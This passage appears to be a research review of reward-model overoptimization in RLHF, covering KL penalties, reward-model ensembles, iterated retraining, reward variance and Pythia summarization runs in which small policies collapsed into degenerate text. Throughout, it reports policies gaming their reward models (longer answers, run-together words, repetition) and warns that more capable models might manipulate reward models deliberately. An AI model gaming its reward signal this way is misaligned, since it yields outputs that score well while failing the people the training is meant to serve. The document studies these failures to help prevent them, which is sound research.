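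In newer experiments, Raychev and colleagues trained policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write stories. Reward models with 4 billion parameters compared pairs of stories and wrote a verdict on each pair. A 32-billion-parameter model provided the gold judgments. The policies learned from the verdicts through online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to fresh pairs of the policy's own outputs.

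When the reward model output its judgment immediately, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. When the reward model generated reasoning first, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak rating of the four, but did so around step 130 of about 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a reward model's weaknesses sooner.

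These results don't directly contradict Gao and colleagues. Raychev and colleagues timed the peaks by training step, and the larger policies may have covered more KL distance in each step. Each setting also had only one training run.

### KL distance means different things for different methods

PPO needed much more KL distance than best-of-n for similar improvements, both to reach its peak and to overoptimize. Without a penalty, PPO's KL distance grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also change in ways that don't affect the reward, such as preferring one synonym over another, and these changes still add to the distance.

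The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward. PPO at first needed a higher proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward eventually peaked higher. KL distance is therefore useful for comparing policies trained by the same method but poor for comparing methods. For example, a DPO policy at 10 nats hasn't necessarily been optimized as hard as a PPO policy at the same distance.

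### The KL penalty acted like early stopping

Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's coefficient, β. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its reference, not on β. A larger β made the policy settle closer to the reference, which had much the same effect as stopping training early.

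β determined where on the law's curve a run ended but did not change the curve. With the same illustrative values, a = 1 and b = 0.5, a penalty that held the policy at 7.4 nats would give the largest possible gold reward, 1.36. A weaker penalty that let the policy drift to 20 nats would give 1.12, and a stronger one that stopped it at 1 nat would give 1.

The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance but left the gold reward unchanged, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues saw signs that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, most of which they had left at their defaults. PPO's own limit on each update, which slows the drift even when β is zero, seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and the researchers don't know why.

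Raychev and colleagues' results are compatible with the KL penalty acting like early stopping. Of the β values they tried, from 0.1 down to 0.002, the smallest gave the highest gold rating, as one would expect if the stronger penalties had kept the policies from reaching their peak ratings. But a penalty can do more if it changes during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that gradually lowering β worked notably better than keeping it fixed, and that periodically replacing the reference policy with the latest version of the trained one worked better still. The paper's explanation is that these resets keep the policy near outputs on which the reward model has already proved reliable.

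The gold reward in Gao and colleagues' runs declined gradually, so the runs provide little evidence on whether a KL penalty can prevent a sudden collapse into a degenerate mode. Stopping early would prevent such a collapse only if someone noticed it in time.

### What two policy sizes leave open

The gold model probably makes overoptimization look milder than it is. It and the proxies are all GPT-3 models, so they may make some of the same mistakes, and a policy that exploits a shared mistake loses no gold reward. In the 2023 version of the paper, Gao and colleagues say their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. This weakens the comparison of the two policies trained against the 3-billion-parameter reward model, which was half the size of the gold model. The gold reward also measures only how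 well people would like the answers, so it gives little evidence about whether either policy incurred an alignment tax.

Extrapolating to stronger policies is risky too. Gao and colleagues warned that the laws may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they thought their own models weren't.

The experiment also doesn't show what happens to policies with fewer than 1.2 billion parameters, the smaller of the two sizes tested. Supervised fine-tuning had made that policy reasonably competent before PPO began. A policy with 100 million parameters might collapse or might gain even more, and either result would be consistent with what Gao and colleagues saw. They acknowledge that two sizes may be too few to reveal a trend. Raychev and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter policy peaked only near the end of training under one type of reward model, so it evidently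 could learn from preferences, but it came from a much newer family of pretrained models.

Later studies have reproduced other parts of the experiment. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) varied the size of the reward model and the amount of data, and found similar curves with Pythia models and a different gold model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran most of its experiments with eight random seeds, which makes its averages more reliable than single runs. But it didn't retest the earlier finding that policy size didn't affect the shape of the curve, and instead cited it to justify its choice of policy.

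## When the reward model improves: which policies benefit

In the controlled study by Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model delayed overoptimization, but the policy always had 1.2 billion parameters. Later experiments, which improved the reward in other ways and used policies of other sizes, show that small policies can gain a lot from a better reward model. A reward model's usefulness depends partly on the outputs the policy produces, so a larger or more accurate reward model is not always better.

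### A larger reward model for the same policy

Hou and colleagues trained more than 20 models in one pipeline, with policies and reward models of 9, about 32 and about 200 billion parameters. Their reward models learned from both preference pairs for chat and answers marked correct or incorrect for mathematics and code. The table gives the scores of the 9-billion-parameter policy before and after PPO with four sampled outputs per prompt.

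| Test | Before PPO | 9-billion reward model | 32-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 |

The larger reward model gave better results on all four reasoning tests. On MMLU it made the small loss slightly worse, and with 16 samples per prompt the score fell to 69.4, an alignment tax of two points. GRPO avoided that loss. On AlignBench, a test of open-ended answers in Chinese, the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one overfitted noise in the preference data. That would explain why its advantage was limited to reasoning, where many of the training labels were based on whether an answer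 was correct rather than which answer someone preferred.

Some of the improvement did not require a larger reward model. With the 9-billion-parameter reward model, sampling 16 outputs per prompt instead of four raised the average over the five tests from 52.3 to 53.0. With four samples, switching to the 32-billion-parameter model raised it from 52.3 to 53.5. For a given number of reward-model training examples, more distinct mathematics questions helped more than extra solutions to the same questions. Extra prompts for the policy helped much less. Over a run with more than 200,000 of them, the reward kept rising while most reasoning scores improved quickly and then leveled off.

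PPO also achieved only part of the improvement possible with the reward models. Reasoning scores rose much more when a reward model picked the best of several sampled answers than they did after PPO with the same number of samples.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar comparison for a 7-billion-parameter policy and reward models of up to 72 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. With the 72-billion-parameter one, answer length stayed much more stable, and accuracy on AIME25, a mathematics competition, was about 3% higher. Code scores differed by less than 1%. The policy was the same size in both cases, so its capacity does not explain why it exploited length much more under the smaller reward model.

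In the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter policy benefited from reward models larger than itself. When the reward models gave a verdict immediately, the average gold rating of the policy's five best checkpoints rose from 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter reward model to 1513 with 8 billion and 1630 with 14 billion. On the Elo scale, the 163-point difference between the lowest and highest ratings means the gold model would prefer the better policy's story about 72% of the time. When the reward models reasoned first, however, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

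### A larger policy with the same reward model

Hou and colleagues also kept the reward model at 32 billion parameters while enlarging the policy. The average gain on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA fell from 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for the 200-billion-parameter one. Judging by their table, the smaller policy gained about 2.8 points on the same average with a reward model of its own size, which is still more than the largest policy gained with the 32-billion-parameter reward model.

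Gains shrank with policy size even when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so the relative size of the smaller reward model may not fully explain the pattern. That model was more than three times the size of the smallest policy but less than a sixth of the size of the largest, so it may have had less to correct in the largest policy's answers. A strong policy also answers more questions correctly to begin with, so it has fewer left to get right. Hou and colleagues point to inaccurate rewards, but they did not test these explanations against each other.

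A policy that gains less can still be the better final model. In Raychev and colleagues' runs with immediate verdicts, the larger policies ended up better. The fitted trend rises by about 176 rating points for each doubling of the policy's size and 136 for each doubling of the reward model's, but it is based on few combinations of sizes.

### Several small reward models instead of one large one

Enlarging a reward model requires a larger pretrained network, which may be expensive or unavailable. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues instead trained five copies of a small reward model on the same data. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determined the data order and the final layer's starting values. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters,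 and a 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. In some runs they flipped 25% of the preference labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

They combined the five rewards in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

R = mean − λ · variance.

Suppose one output gets rewards of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, while another gets 0.5 from four reward models and 4.0 from the fifth. Averaging the rewards ranks the second output higher, 1.2 to 1.0, because of a single faulty reward model. The first output ranks higher under the minimum, 0.9 to 0.5, and under the disagreement penalty with λ = 0.5, about 1.0 to 0.22.

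In best-of-n sampling with an ensemble of 44-million-parameter reward models, using the minimum score or penalizing disagreement between the models removed all visible overoptimization up to 12,500 samples. Using the mean score did so only when the labels were clean. The final gold reward was about 30% higher than with a single reward model for clean labels, and up to about 75% higher for noisy ones.

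PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. With the minimum or the disagreement penalty, adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented overoptimization and barely reduced performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which held the gold reward well below what the ensembles achieved. These runs show that a policy trained on a better reward can need less of a KL constraint to keep it near its starting point.

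Sample outputs suggest that ensembles also reduced repetition. When asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model named the right one, then repeated in slightly different words that it was a major hub for airlines. The policies trained on the ensemble's minimum reward and with the disagreement penalty didn't repeat themselves, although they got some facts wrong. But on another prompt, the policy trained with the disagreement penalty did repeat itself. These samples are too few to establish how often each policy did so.

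Ensembles still helped when each reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, about as many as the policy. But all five members start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same comparisons, so they may make the same mistake. Their scores would then agree, and neither the minimum nor the penalty would correct it.

### Retraining the reward model on the policy's own outputs

In iterated training, developers repeatedly collect new preferences on the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and optimize the policy again, which keeps the reward model up to date as the policy drifts. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added preferences for 1,000 instructions. The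 KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the policy could move far from its reference.

After one round, the gold reward collapsed to negative values beyond a KL distance of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model each time kept a positive gold reward even at such distances. Training the reward model on all the preferences collected so far gave the best results, but it also gave the model four times as much data. Training on only the newest 1,000 comparisons still prevented the collapse, which more data can't explain. This suggests that much of the benefit came from training the reward model on outputs closer to those it would later score.

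Bai and colleagues suspected that their small policies were unstable because the reward model had been trained on the outputs of much larger ones. Wolf and colleagues did not test that explanation, but their 410-million-parameter policy withstood a great deal of optimization when the reward model was trained on that policy's outputs.

The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. It also depended on restarting from the SFT model. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. By then its outputs had become less varied, so it had fewer alternatives to learn from. A better reward model can therefore fail to help a policy whose outputs have already narrowed.

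### An accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies reward variance as another property that matters for reinforcement learning. This is the variance of the reward over outputs the policy samples for a given prompt. It depends on how far apart the reward model scores the outputs that this particular policy tends to produce, whereas accuracy depends only on whether the reward model ranks outputs correctly.

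Suppose a prompt has a poor, a fair and a good answer. Reward model A ranks all three correctly, but reward model B swaps the fair and good answers.

| Answer | Reward from A | Reward from B |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 0.1 | 1 |
| Good | 1 | 0.9 |

A weak policy gives the poor and fair answers half the time each and almost never gives the good one. When a policy gives two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, and their rewards differ by g, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p)g². For the weak policy, this is 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025 with A and 0.25 × 1² = 0.25 with B, a hundred times more. In the simplest model of training, where every answer has its own adjustable parameter and there is no KL penalty, the odds of the fair answer grow ten times faster with B at first, so the less accurate reward model is initially better for this policy.

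A strong policy might instead give the fair and good answers half the time each. The reward variance is then 0.25 × 0.9² = 0.2025 with A and 0.0025 with B. Training with A quickly makes the good answer more common, while training with B slowly makes it rarer. The rewards are the same as before, but A is now the better reward model. Its large reward for the good answer helps the weak policy little, because that policy hardly ever samples the good answer.

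Razin and colleagues prove that low variance slows training in general. Their lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the bound ten times longer. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy. They also prove, for the simplified policies in the example, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one.

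Multiplying all the rewards by a constant does not solve the problem. When outputs have nearly equal rewards, the estimate of which way to change the policy is mostly sampling noise, and scaling magnifies the noise too. In preliminary experiments, scaling made no difference to the trends.

To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with RLOO. They varied the share of the reward model's training prompts that were paired with the policy's own outputs rather than answers from an existing dataset. They also made a version of the gold reward that shrank the differences between outputs a thousandfold for half of the prompts but kept every ranking the same. The table gives the main cases, with rewards normalized to a common scale.

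| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with shrunken differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

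The shrunken gold reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the learned reward models worked better than the original gold reward. After one pass, the increase in gold reward correlated strongly with variance (0.83) and negatively with accuracy on the dataset's answers (−0.51). The second correlation is negative partly because the comparison includes the shrunken gold reward, which is perfectly accurate but was deliberately flattened. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

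Reward model accuracy mattered more as training continued. With the learned reward models, the gold reward leveled off sooner and could decline, because their errors eventually harmed the policy. A fast reward model is therefore most useful in short runs.

The researchers then trained Pythia and Llama policies with up to about 3 billion parameters, using four publicly available reward models. Different policies gained the most gold reward from different reward models. The least accurate of the four gave the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own reward the most, but the gold reward did not rise to match. Accuracy and variance were both necessary.

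### What accuracy on a benchmark predicts

Variance doesn't matter for best-of-n sampling, because the method uses only the reward model's ranking of the answers. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This may be why scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of whether reward models pick out the better answers, predicted best-of-n results well but were not enough to predict the results of reinforcement learning. Those also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model lineage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on this benchmark was negatively correlated with how much a reward model improved a policy, and that accuracy on the training prompts was a much better guide to which reward model would improve it most.

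Large differences in reward model accuracy can still outweigh other factors. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) ran PPO with four reward models of about 7 billion parameters each, so size could not explain the results. The reward models' accuracy on a mixed test set was 46%, 70%, 72% and 78%, and the resulting policies' scores on the same set rose in that order. On helpfulness alone, the third reward model beat the fourth. Since the weakest one did worse than guessing, the comparison mainly shows that a bad reward model does harm, and is weaker evidence on how to choose between two fairly good ones.

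Raychev and colleagues found that policy size can affect which kind of reward model works better. At every size, their reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories than those that answered immediately. But in seven of eight pairings of policy size and reward model size, the reward model that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating. The exception was the 0.6-billion-parameter policy, the smallest, when trained with 4-billion-parameter reward models. Its peak rating was 35 points higher with the one that reasoned first, which is within the margin of error. With reward models of the same size, the one that answered immediately led by 113 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, 135 for the 4-billion-parameter policy and 302 for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

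The more accurate reward model harmed the largest policy most and did not detectably harm the smallest. The cause is unclear, because the two types of reward model were also trained by different methods, and the gold model gave immediate verdicts and may have favored policies trained with reward models that did the same. Another model, asked to compare stories from 4-billion-parameter policies, preferred those trained with immediate verdicts in only 42 of 80 cases. A policy could also be repetitive and still get a high gold rating. In one setting, the best-rated policy opened 94% of its stories with the same line.

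### Larger reward models are not reliably harder to fool

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a sufficiently large reward model resists exploitation, using RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair is sound, and the other contains a flaw that might earn undeserved reward, such as an invented authority, a missing step in the reasoning or a deleted caveat. In the legal and policy questions, about two thirds of the set, the flawed answers are almost exactly as long as the sound ones, so a preference for length can't explain a reward model's errors on these questions.

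The researchers tested eight public reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on 967 of the pairs. The smallest preferred the sound answer 67.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The largest, at 79.9%, did worse than a 3-billion-parameter model (82.8%) and an 8-billion-parameter one (84.1%). Models of 7 and 8 billion parameters from other developers scored 71.0% and 71.8%. One 3-billion-parameter model chose the sound answer only 21% of the time when the flawed one had its caveats removed.

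Within a family, the larger models scored higher. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model scored 79.9%, and its 1.8-billion-parameter version scored 70.0%. The two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 3 and 0.6 billion parameters, scored 82.8% and 67.5%, although they came from different pretrained models. But the larger InternLM2 model made more mistakes than the smaller one on two of the three kinds of false or unsupported authority. Across families, training data and method evidently mattered more than size.

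The researchers also improved reward models without enlarging them. A typical reward model computes its score by multiplying its final internal representation of an answer by a list of weights. The researchers used a few pairs that each model had judged wrongly to find which directions in that representation went with the flaws, then removed those directions from the weights. This raised the rate of correct choices on the targeted flaws by an average of 21 percentage points across the eight models, and from 53% to 85.5% for the smallest. These results are from fixed pairs, however, and a policy in training could learn to exploit flaws that the pairs do not include.

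### Pairing a small policy with a reward model

The choice of reward model can matter as much as the size of the policy. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with reward models that gave immediate verdicts, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reward model reached a rating of 1645, while a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with an 8-billion-parameter reward model reached 1513. When the reward models reasoned first, the smaller policy with the larger reward model did better, reaching 1488 compared with 1402 for the reverse pairing.

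Developers who deploy a small model have a practical reason to train it with a stronger reward model, since they need the reward model only during training. A larger policy would require extra compute every time someone uses it.

This pairing also makes a failure weaker evidence for a minimum policy size. The one-billion-parameter policy that collapsed in the summarization experiment had a weak one-billion-parameter reward model, so its failure may be due to bad rewards, a lack of capacity, or both. A fairer test would use a larger reward model trained on the small policy's own outputs, and would check that its rewards for those outputs were accurate and well separated.

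## Summarization with Pythia models: a 1B policy that collapsed, and what the KL penalty prevented

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) is a public reproduction of OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts, one of the early projects to train language models on human preferences. It uses the openly released Pythia models. The policies with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters improved a great deal, but two of the four runs with 1 billion parameters went badly wrong, and at least one of these produced text with no spaces between the words. Later runs with the same models show that a policy this small can learn the task, so these failures don't establish a minimum size. Whether it succeeds often depends on the quality of the reward model.

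### Four runs at each size

The task is to write a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), the summary that Reddit users sometimes add to a long post. Supervised fine-tuning used about 117,000 posts with human-written summaries, and the reward models trained on about 93,000 human comparisons. PPO then sampled a million summaries, making about eight and a half passes through the posts. The KL coefficient β was 0.05.

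Huang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion (1B), 2.8B and 6.9B parameters and repeated every stage with four random seeds. Each policy had a reward model of the same size. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update, was 3 × 10⁻⁶ for every stage and size, whereas OpenAI had tuned it separately for each stage. Huang and colleagues wanted a recipe that others could repeat, so they published the failed runs instead of adjusting the settings until every run worked.

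A summary could have at most 53 tokens. The reward model scores a summary at its end-of-text marker, and one that reached the limit without the marker received a fixed reward of −1.

Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between each policy's summary and the human-written one. Win rates rose with model size, and GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries nearly 80% of the time. Both larger sizes also outperformed a 1.3-billion-parameter policy that OpenAI had released from the original project. PPO made the summaries longer, and longer summaries won more often, but the PPO policies still beat the SFT models when the summaries were of similar length.

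### Words without spaces

In two of the 1B runs, the KL distance reached about 50 and 85 nats, and the policy's summaries won less than 20% of the comparisons judged by GPT-3.5. These two runs still earned a higher training reward than the others, even after the KL penalty. At β = 0.05, the penalty was about 2.5 for one run and 4.25 for the other, so the reward model's score had to rise by more than that for the total reward to increase. The 1B reward models' scores for the summaries in the validation data had a standard deviation of about 1.7. In the run with the larger KL distance, the policy's outputs therefore scored over two and a half standard deviations higher than its earlier ones. The optimization did raise the reward, but the reward model was giving high scores to poor summaries.

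One of the summaries began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia" and continued without spaces, describing how much this hurt and asking for advice. With the spaces restored, it would be a passable summary, so the policy could evidently still identify what a post was about.

Huang and colleagues do not explain why the reward model scored such text highly. One possible reason is the length limit. A longer summary can cover more of the post, and people slightly preferred longer ones. The summaries they chose had a median length of 32 tokens, compared with 30 for those they rejected. If a policy can't exceed 53 tokens, any trick that fits more content within that limit might raise its score.

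Leaving out spaces is not such a trick, because the limit counts tokens rather than characters. Pythia's tokenizer normally stores a space as part of the word that follows it, so removing the space saves no tokens and may even split the text into more of them. Leaving out whole words does save tokens. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) includes a summary of this kind from another 1B Pythia policy that had overoptimized on the same task. It consists of short phrases separated by slashes, such as "possible dates" and "feelings for girl", with hardly a complete sentence.

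A more likely explanation for the missing spaces is that the reward model was trained on almost no text like this. Its scores for such text were therefore close to arbitrary and happened to be high, so PPO made the policy produce more of it.

The KL penalty should have discouraged such strings, since the reference policy rarely writes them. But 85 nats over 53 tokens is only 1.6 nats per token, so each token was on average about five times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference. The divergence may have stayed this low because a language model tends to continue a pattern once it has started. After a few words without spaces, the reference policy would probably also be fairly likely to write another.

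### A weak reward model

The 1B policies learned from the least accurate reward models in the study. The table gives two measures, each averaged over several runs.

| Reward model | Agreement with people | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | about 40% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 76.7% |

The 1B and 6.9B reward models differed by only a few percentage points in how often they agreed with people, although on one batch of comparisons the 1B models were near chance (50.8%) while the 6.9B models reached 65.3%. The gap was much larger for agreement with GPT-3.5, where the 1B models agreed only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

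These two results are hard to reconcile. The larger reward models agreed with both people and GPT-3.5 most of the time, which suggests that people and GPT-3.5 largely preferred the same summaries. A reward model that agreed with people 63% of the time should then agree with GPT-3.5 more than half the time. Huang and colleagues conclude only that the 1B model had learned a different set of preferences.

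If the 40% figure is right, it also affects how to read the win rates, because GPT-3.5 judged the final summaries too. A policy that maximized the 1B reward would have moved away from what the judge preferred, whatever its size. Any reader would reject the run-together words, but this mismatch could have lowered the scores of 1B policies that wrote normally.

Huang and colleagues did not train a 1B policy with a larger reward model, or a larger policy with a 1B reward model, so their experiment can't separate the effect of policy size from that of reward model size. The reward models' accuracy also doesn't explain why only two of the four 1B runs went wrong, since it varied by just 0.2 percentage points between seeds.

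### 1B runs that did not collapse

The researchers describe only two of the 1B runs as overoptimized and say little about the other two. But their sample outputs from a 1B policy after PPO are ordinary English. In one post, a man who has been with his girlfriend for five years describes his feelings for a friend. The SFT model's summary mentions the feelings but not the girlfriend, while the PPO policy's summary covers the relationship, the new feelings and his confusion. A 6.9B reward model that was not used to train this policy gave the PPO summary a score of 2.87, the SFT summary −3.42 and the human-written one −1.66. A few samples don't establish how good the policy was overall, but they show that at least one 1B run produced coherent summaries that a better reward model also scored highly.

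Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a public training tool, provides stronger evidence. Its developers tested the tool by running PPO from a 1B SFT model and a 1B reward model that Huang and colleagues had released, with the same learning rate, β and number of sampled summaries as before. GPT-4o mini preferred the trained policy's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model's.

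This was a single run with a different judge and slightly different code, and its reward model may have come from one of the seeds that trained well. Still, a 1B policy nearly doubled its win rate with a 1B reward model, so the network was large enough to represent a much better summarizer than the one it started from. But training the 1B policies was unreliable, since nearly the same procedure could improve one run and ruin another.

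### Better rewards for the same small policy

Ono and colleagues tested the reward model's role more directly. They used the same collection of posts and trained Pythia policies with a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of rewards in each group. As in Gao and colleagues' study, a gold model both labeled the training comparisons and evaluated the results, here by comparing the trained policy's summaries with human-written ones. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the 1B policy and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones.

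| Policy | Reward model | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1B, trained on 116,000 comparisons | 15.7% | 21.0% |
| 1B | 1B, trained on about 580,000 comparisons | 15.7% | 63.3% |
| 1B | 1B, retrained on the policy's outputs during the run | 15.7% | 57.6% |
| 2.8B | 2.8B, trained on 116,000 comparisons | 25.2% | 63.6% |
| 6.9B | 1B | 46.4% | 87.3% |

With the smallest dataset, the 1B policy reached a win rate of 55.8% partway through training and then lost most of the gain. Training the reward model on five times as many comparisons, or repeatedly retraining it on the policy's latest outputs, let a policy of the same size finish near or above that peak. Both results come from single runs, and Ono and colleagues readjusted β when they changed the amount of data. But the improvements were around 40 points, compared with a spread of about five points between seeds in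 the first row.

The extra data improved the reward model less than one might expect from these results. Averaged over training, it ranked pairs of the policy's own summaries correctly 58.3% of the time, up from 52.9%. This gain is about as large as the accuracy gap between Huang and colleagues' 1B and 2.8B reward models on human comparisons, so a gap of four points may matter more than it seems to. The collapse probably caused some of the 5.4-point difference, since a policy that drifts into strange text also makes its reward model less accurate. Ono and colleagues' 1B and 2.8B reward models started with comparable accuracy, but the 1B model lost accuracy substantially faster during training.

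They could also rescue the 1B policy without changing the reward model at all. Their method estimates how easily a small error in the reward model could reverse an update. For summary j in a group, it computes

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖,

where A_j is the reward minus the group's average, h_j is the reward model's final internal representation of the summary, and h̄ is the average representation for the group. Δ_j is the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would move the summary from above average to below average, or the reverse. Training then multiplies A_j by 1 − ε/Δ_j. Summaries whose sign is hard to flip keep nearly their full weight, and those with Δ_j below ε push the policy in the opposite direction. The researchers set ε separately for each batch, so that a chosen share of the summaries fell below it.

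With this change, the 1B policy finished with a win rate of 60.0%, averaged over three seeds, compared with 21.0% without it using the same reward model. When GPT-4.1 Nano and Gemma 3 judged the policies, the win rates shifted by up to 22 points, but the new method stayed well ahead.

In contrast, an ensemble of three reward models with a penalty for disagreement made things worse. The 1B policy ended at about 6%, whether the reward models had 410 million or 1 billion parameters. One of the resulting summaries mostly repeats the word "help". A similar ensemble had worked well for Coste and colleagues on a different task, so the reward models here may have had more errors in common.

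The last row of the table is the best evidence here that policy size matters. With a 1B reward model, the 6.9B policy gained 41 points, while the 1B policy with the smallest dataset gained about five. The comparison is imperfect because the two reward models were trained on labels from different judges, the 6.9B policy started from a much higher win rate, and there was only one run. The choice of final judge explains little of the gap, since GPT-4.1 Nano gave the 1B policy a win rate of only 28.6%. A larger policy may well be less affected by a poor reward model, perhaps because more of its initial summaries are good.

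Parameter count alone is a poor predictor of whether preference optimization helps, even among small policies. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from the newer Qwen2.5 family rose from 27.3% to 66.9% on the Reddit posts with a reward model of its own size. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the same pretrained model fell from 37.8% to 26.9%, and a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 47.9% to 42.3%. The AlpacaFarm reward models were trained on about 10,000 distinct prompts, compared with 116,000 for the Reddit posts.

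### How much a stronger KL penalty helped

If the KL penalty works like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, the right β should have kept Ono and colleagues' 1B policy near its peak. They tried six values with the ordinary method: 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. The highest final win rate, the 21.0% in the table, came from 0.01. Larger values kept the policy closer to its reference but limited how much it could improve.

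The sweep went from β = 0.01 to 0.1, skipping 0.05, the value used in the successful Hugging Face run. A well-chosen β might have preserved more of the gain. But even stopping at the ideal point would have left the policy slightly behind the new method, whose final gold reward was higher than the policy's peak. The new method still needed a KL penalty, and failed when β was 0.001.

A large KL distance does not by itself show that a policy is failing. In the run with β = 0.01, the gold reward peaked at a KL distance of about 100 nats, further from the reference than either of Huang and colleagues' failed policies. The two groups used different training algorithms, sampling settings and reward models, any of which could change how far a policy can drift before it fails.

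### An entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested what happens without the penalty. They trained Pythia policies of the same three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, largely following Huang and colleagues' recipe but using RLOO. In place of the KL penalty, they gave each policy a bonus for being unpredictable. For a summary with |y| tokens, the reward became

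r(x,y) − (α/|y|) · log π(y|x),

where α is the entropy coefficient. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the second term adds reward, and it adds more when the output is less probable under the policy. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the bonus measures entropy, or how varied the outputs are. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps the policy from collecting a larger bonus simply by writing more.

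An entropy bonus rewards variety, so a policy trained with one might seem unlikely to settle into a single bad pattern. The researchers also had a theoretical reason to try the bonus, because they showed that SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy, can be derived from an entropy bonus just as DPO can be derived from a KL penalty.

But the entropy bonus does not favor good writing. The KL penalty strongly disfavors text that the reference policy almost never writes. With an entropy bonus, before the division by length, the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/α) and does not depend on the reference policy, so only the reward model distinguishes run-together words from fluent English. Unlike the entropy bonus, the KL penalty also grows as the policy drifts from the reference, which pulls the policy back.

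Çağatan and Akgün tried six values of α, from 0.01 to 0.5, and several learning rates. They measured success by how often GPT-4o mini chose the policy's summaries over the human-written ones.

| Policy | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, 10⁻⁷ | Entropy bonus, 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Stable | Overoptimized | Stable | Not tried |
| 2.8B | Stable | Overoptimized | Overoptimized | Overoptimized |
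| 6.9B | Stable | Overoptimized | Stable | Not tried |

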